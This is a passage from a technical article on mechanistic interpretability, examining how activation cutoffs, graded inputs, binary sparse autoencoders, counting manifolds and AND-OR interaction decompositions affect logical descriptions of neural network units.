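| Count the unit as on from | Formula | Width of the range of cutoffs that gives this formula |
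|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least two of a, b, not-c | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | (a OR b) AND NOT c | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | a AND NOT c | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | a AND b AND NOT c | 0.8 |

The widths in the last column equal the weights in the earlier sum of these four formulas, and that sum equals the unit's exact output. The widths and weights match because an output passes every cutoff up to its own size.

Choosing one cutoff keeps one formula and discards the other three. If all eight input combinations are equally common, whether the unit fires carries one bit of information about the input. The exact output carries two bits, because the size of a positive output reveals which combination produced it.

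### How researchers choose the cutoff

There is no standard rule. Mu and Andreas used the top 0.5% of activations, while Yan and colleagues use the top 5% in their simulations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) bases the cutoff on the mean. An appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tries cutoffs one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way from the lowest observed activation to the highest. Simple versions of these rules give all four formulas for the example unit:

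| Rule | All eight rows equally common | Each feature on one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| above the mean output | (a OR b) AND NOT c | at least two of a, b, not-c |
| from a quarter of the maximum | a AND NOT c | a AND NOT c |
| from half of the maximum | a AND b AND NOT c | a AND b AND NOT c |
| top 5% of inputs, with ties | a AND b AND NOT c | a AND NOT c |

The weights are the same throughout. In the first and last rows, the formula changes only because some inputs become rarer, so a formula found with such a rule partly describes the dataset.

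The same appendix argues that, besides showing that a feature is active exactly when a concept is present, a researcher must explain the size of the activation or show that the size doesn't matter. To test whether it matters, the appendix describes turning every activation in a circuit into a step function. The step's two levels are the average activation below the cutoff and the average above it, and training moves gradually from the original activations to the steps. If the model's loss on the task then stays low, the circuit doesn't need the exact activation sizes.

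### Inputs that come in degrees

A formula also needs a cutoff for each of its letters. At a strength of 0.4, neither a nor b can activate the example unit alone, but together they give an output of 0.22. The formula for the unit's firing therefore depends on how strong the active features are:

| Strength of every active feature | When the unit fires |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | never |
| 0.4 | a AND b AND NOT c |
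| 0.6 | a AND NOT c |
| 0.7 | (a OR b) AND NOT c |
| 1 | at least two of a, b, not-c |

These are the same four formulas. Multiplying every input by t has the same effect on firing as dividing the bias by t, so weaker inputs act like a more negative bias. Raising the output cutoff also acts like making the bias more negative.

Many small inputs can also add up. Fifty features, each with a weight of 1 and a strength of 0.02, together add 1 to a unit's pre-activation, although each would count as off under most cutoffs. Interference between features in superposition can produce many faint activations like these.

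Inhibition has the opposite problem, because a large enough input can overcome it. If a = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the example unit outputs 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4, even though most of its formulas include "NOT c". Feature c cancels the effect of a only when a is at most 0.5 + 1.2c. The output of a ReLU unit has no upper limit, so no finite negative weight can guarantee inhibition unless something else limits the inputs.

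A later unit may depend only on how strongly its input features are active. On 0/1 inputs, ReLU(x − y) matches "x AND NOT y". On graded inputs, it is positive whenever x is larger than y. If both features are always on, the formula is always false, but the unit's output still shows whether x is stronger than y and, if so, by how much.

We can measure what is lost for the example unit by drawing each active feature's strength uniformly from 0 to 1, as in the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues.

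| Features on | Does the unit fire at full strength? | How often it fires at random strengths |
|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 50% |
| b | yes | 38% |
| a, b | yes | 84% |
| a, c | no | 10% |
| b, c | no | 5% |
| a, b, c | yes | 35% |

If each feature is on 10% of the time, the overlap between "(a OR b) AND NOT c" and the unit's firing falls from 0.99 when active features are at full strength to 0.45 when their strengths are random. The overlap rises to 0.96 if a counts as on only above 0.5 and b only above 0.625, the strengths at which each activates the unit alone. But those cutoffs depend on this unit's weights and bias, so a would mean something different in the formula for a unit that weights the same features differently. The soft Boolean logic that Adler and colleagues found in small networks has the same limitation.

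### Forcing features to be on or off

How much is lost in practice depends on how much information learned features carry in the strength of their activations. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders and transcoders whose features can only be 0 or 1. They did so partly because some features make sense only when strongly active. For example, one ordinary transcoder feature fired inside the documentation text of Python programs when its activation was in the top 70% of its range, but in unrelated contexts when it was lower.

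The experiments used two sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small language models. In both the binary and ordinary versions, at most k features could be active on each token. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used the explanation to separate 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 random ones that didn't.

In the model with 135 million parameters, binary features were easier to explain than ordinary ones when every feature counted equally. However, inserting the binary versions into the model increased its prediction error more than inserting the ordinary ones. Some binary features also fired extremely often, and these were hard to interpret. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on over half of all word-pieces, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fired, binary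 features were no longer easier to explain.

They suspect that information moved from weak activations into the frequent features, and suggest that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove. A less sweeping explanation is that recording an amount takes several yes-or-no features, as the four formulas for the example unit show, so a coder with a fixed number of active features must use some of them for amounts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

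Binary features did better in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where they scored higher even after weighting by frequency, at 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another, although this was a single training run. Quirke and colleagues still advise against binary features for most purposes and propose mixing binary and continuous ones.

Other work found that little is lost. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction error between its binary features and ordinary ones. It uses a different training objective, and reconstruction error doesn't measure the effect on the model's predictions, so the two results are compatible. *Less is Enough* (2026) selects training data by checking which features the samples activate. For this purpose, weighting features by their average strength improved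 the results only slightly over recording whether any sample activated them.

### Weak and strong activations

A high cutoff can also leave out most of what a unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each unit's output to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every test image. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on average. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

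Strong activations still matter more per image, since the top 0.2% had nearly eight times the average effect. The totals may also exaggerate the importance of weak activations. They add the sizes of helpful and harmful changes without letting them cancel, so many tiny, haphazard changes can make a large total.

Weak activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. One ResNet-50 unit activated strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. A formula fitted to its strongest activations would leave out the animals, while one fitted with a low cutoff would join both groups with OR and lose the difference in activation strength.

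Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tried to use such differences to control language models. They worked with single coordinates of a late layer's output, which, unlike ReLU outputs, can be negative. For each topic, such as business news, they took the range within 2.5 standard deviations of a coordinate's mean on that topic, which covers nearly all of its values there. They set the coordinate to zero only when its value fell inside that range.

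In Llama-3.2-3B, with 30% of the coordinates selected, zeroing the coordinates entirely and zeroing only the range both reduced accuracy on the target news topic by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with the first method and 48 with the second. Perplexity rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with the first and to 8.0 with the second.

The activation amounts therefore helped to separate topics, but a loss of 48 points suggests that the ranges overlap a good deal. Zeroing a range is also a smaller intervention than zeroing everything, so zeroing a different range of values that occurs equally often would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right range.

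### Quantities spread over several features

Some features make sense only as a group, because together they represent a number. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the line already contains, although its input consists of word-pieces.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features whose activations rise and fall as the line gets longer. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the character count lies between them. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of its variation. When the researchers replaced the activations in those six directions with the average for another count,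 the model's prediction about the line break changed.

If two neighbouring features are on at every count, their on/off pattern can take only nine values, each covering a block of about 17 characters on average. Guessing the middle of the block would typically be wrong by about 5 characters. That is as large as the error of the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on the full activations, so reducing the features to on and off would add about as much error as the probes already have.

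The decision to break a line compares two amounts, the space left on the line and the length of the next word. Both are present at every step, so knowing that they are "on" doesn't help decide whether to break the line. If each amount has one true-or-false variable for each length from 1 to 15 characters, the rule "the word is longer than the space" has 105 cases. The model represents the two amounts in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a single weighted sum with a cutoff can make the comparison.

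Models other than Claude also count this way. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found features with hill-shaped responses to position, and noted that automatic labels often missed their role in counting. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracked a small transformer as it learned to break lines, and found that a counting curve emerged at the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the directions that contain the curve had no effect early in training, but had more effect as the curve formed.

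Other quantities have similar structure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. Sparse autoencoders split these curves among many features. Of the features for years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

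Features that cover different parts of a curve are rarely active together, so a researcher might mistake "Wednesday AND NOT Thursday" for a learned exclusion when the two features represent different values of one variable.

On/off patterns can still show which features belong together, even if they lose the position on the curve. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for days, colours and temperatures and tried to sort them by concept. Two methods separated them best: a statistical model fitted to the features' on/off states, and a measure of how often one feature is active when another is. Correlating the features' activation strengths did not separate them.

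### Describing a unit as a sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng propose replacing logical formulas with weighted sums, such as 2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski + 2.0 × sled. Each concept's value is the probability that it is present in the image, taken from human labels or a separate image model. They search for up to ten concepts whose weighted sum best predicts the unit's activation.

Even these explanations, which include amounts, missed most of what ResNet-50's units did. Predictions from the better version had an average correlation of 0.38 with the units' real activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method tested. When each unit's activation was replaced with the prediction, the explanations scored 0.07 for how well they preserved the network's losses, on a scale where 0 means no better than using the unit's average activation and 1 is perfect. The best earlier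 method scored 0.02.

The earlier methods in this comparison don't combine up to ten concepts, so some of the improvement may come from longer explanations. A weighted sum also isn't always better than a formula. The table gives the share of the example unit's variance that each description leaves unexplained on 0/1 inputs, using the best weights for the sum and the best two output levels for the formula.

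| Description | All eight rows equally common | Each feature on one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| best weighted sum of a, b and c | 30% | 14% |
| best single formula | 16% | 23% |

A sum works well when features are sparse, because they usually act alone, but interactions matter more when features often occur together. In the first column, the sum is 0.175 + 0.4a + 0.3b − 0.5c, which gives −0.325 when only c is on, although a ReLU unit cannot output a negative number.

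### Weighted sums of ANDs

Adding terms for combinations makes the description exact on 0/1 inputs. The example unit equals

0.5a + 0.3b + 0.5ab − 0.5ac − 0.3bc − 0.4abc,

where ab is 1 if both a and b are on and 0 otherwise. To find the coefficients, start with single features. The unit outputs 0.5 for a alone and 0.3 for b alone, which gives the first two. With both on it outputs 1.3, and 1.3 − 0.5 − 0.3 leaves 0.5 for ab. Feature c has no term of its own because turning it on alone leaves the output at zero.

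Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses this method to explain whole networks. Its variables are usually words or image regions, and "off" means that a fixed baseline value replaces the word or region. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, write v(L) for the network's output when only the inputs in the set L are present. The AND interaction of a set S is then

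I(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L) over all subsets L of S,

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), the example is "raining cats and dogs". Those four words may have a joint effect that pushes the output towards "heavy rain" and disappears if any of them is masked.

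Li and Zhang also define OR interactions, which apply when at least one input in a set is present. For example, "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make a film review negative. They divide the network's output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the division that minimizes the total size of the interactions. They can also allow a small error, such as 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full input and the fully masked input.

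These interactions describe the function the network computes, not its parts. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) says that a network can have an AND interaction without any unit devoted to it.

### Why an exact match proves little

A weighted sum of ANDs can match any function of 0/1 inputs exactly. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ input combinations and 2ⁿ coefficients, counting the constant. The coefficient for each set of inputs is the difference between the function's value when only those inputs are 1 and the sum of the coefficients for all smaller sets within it. Even a table of random numbers can be matched this way, so an exact match is no evidence that a network uses logic, and only the number and size of the terms can be informative.

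*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that a few large interactions are enough to match a network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* gives a theoretical reason to expect few. If the output is fairly stable under masking, the number of AND interactions larger than τ grows at most like n^ξ/τ, where ξ depends on how smooth the function is. *Two-Phase Dynamics* reports exponents between 0.9 and 1.2. With ten inputs, n^1.2 is about 16, while there are 1,024 possible sets of inputs. The figure of 16 leaves out the division by τ and any constant factors.

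A unit can have few terms without computing a logical formula. For example, a plain sum of ten inputs has ten terms and no interactions. A claim about AND is supported only if the large terms include sets of two or more inputs.

The number of terms also depends on the choice of building blocks. An OR of ten inputs is a single OR interaction but takes 1,023 AND interactions. The example unit can likewise be written entirely with ORs:

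0.1a + 0.1b − 1.2c − 0.1(a OR b) + 0.9(a OR c) + 0.7(b OR c) − 0.4(a OR b OR c).

This is as exact as the sum of ANDs, but c has a large negative term of its own here and none in that sum, so a coefficient can't be read as the effect of one part of the unit. Dividing the output between ANDs and ORs can give an explanation with fewer terms, but the result then depends on the preference for fewer terms as well as on the network.

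The baseline makes a difference too. If c counts as "masked" when it is on, the variable becomes "not c", and the example unit equals

0.1(a AND b) + 0.5(a AND NOT c) + 0.3(b AND NOT c) + 0.4(a AND b AND NOT c).

There are now four terms instead of six, all positive. The first three ANDs are the ones in the unit's firing formula, "at least two of a, b, not-c". The right baseline is less clear for a word in a sentence.

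All these sums preserve the size of the output but still treat each input as on or off. If a = 0.4 and the other features are off, the sum of ANDs gives 0.2, while the unit outputs 0. The unit's original expression, with three weights, a bias and a cutoff at zero, is shorter than any of these sums and is correct for inputs of any strength.
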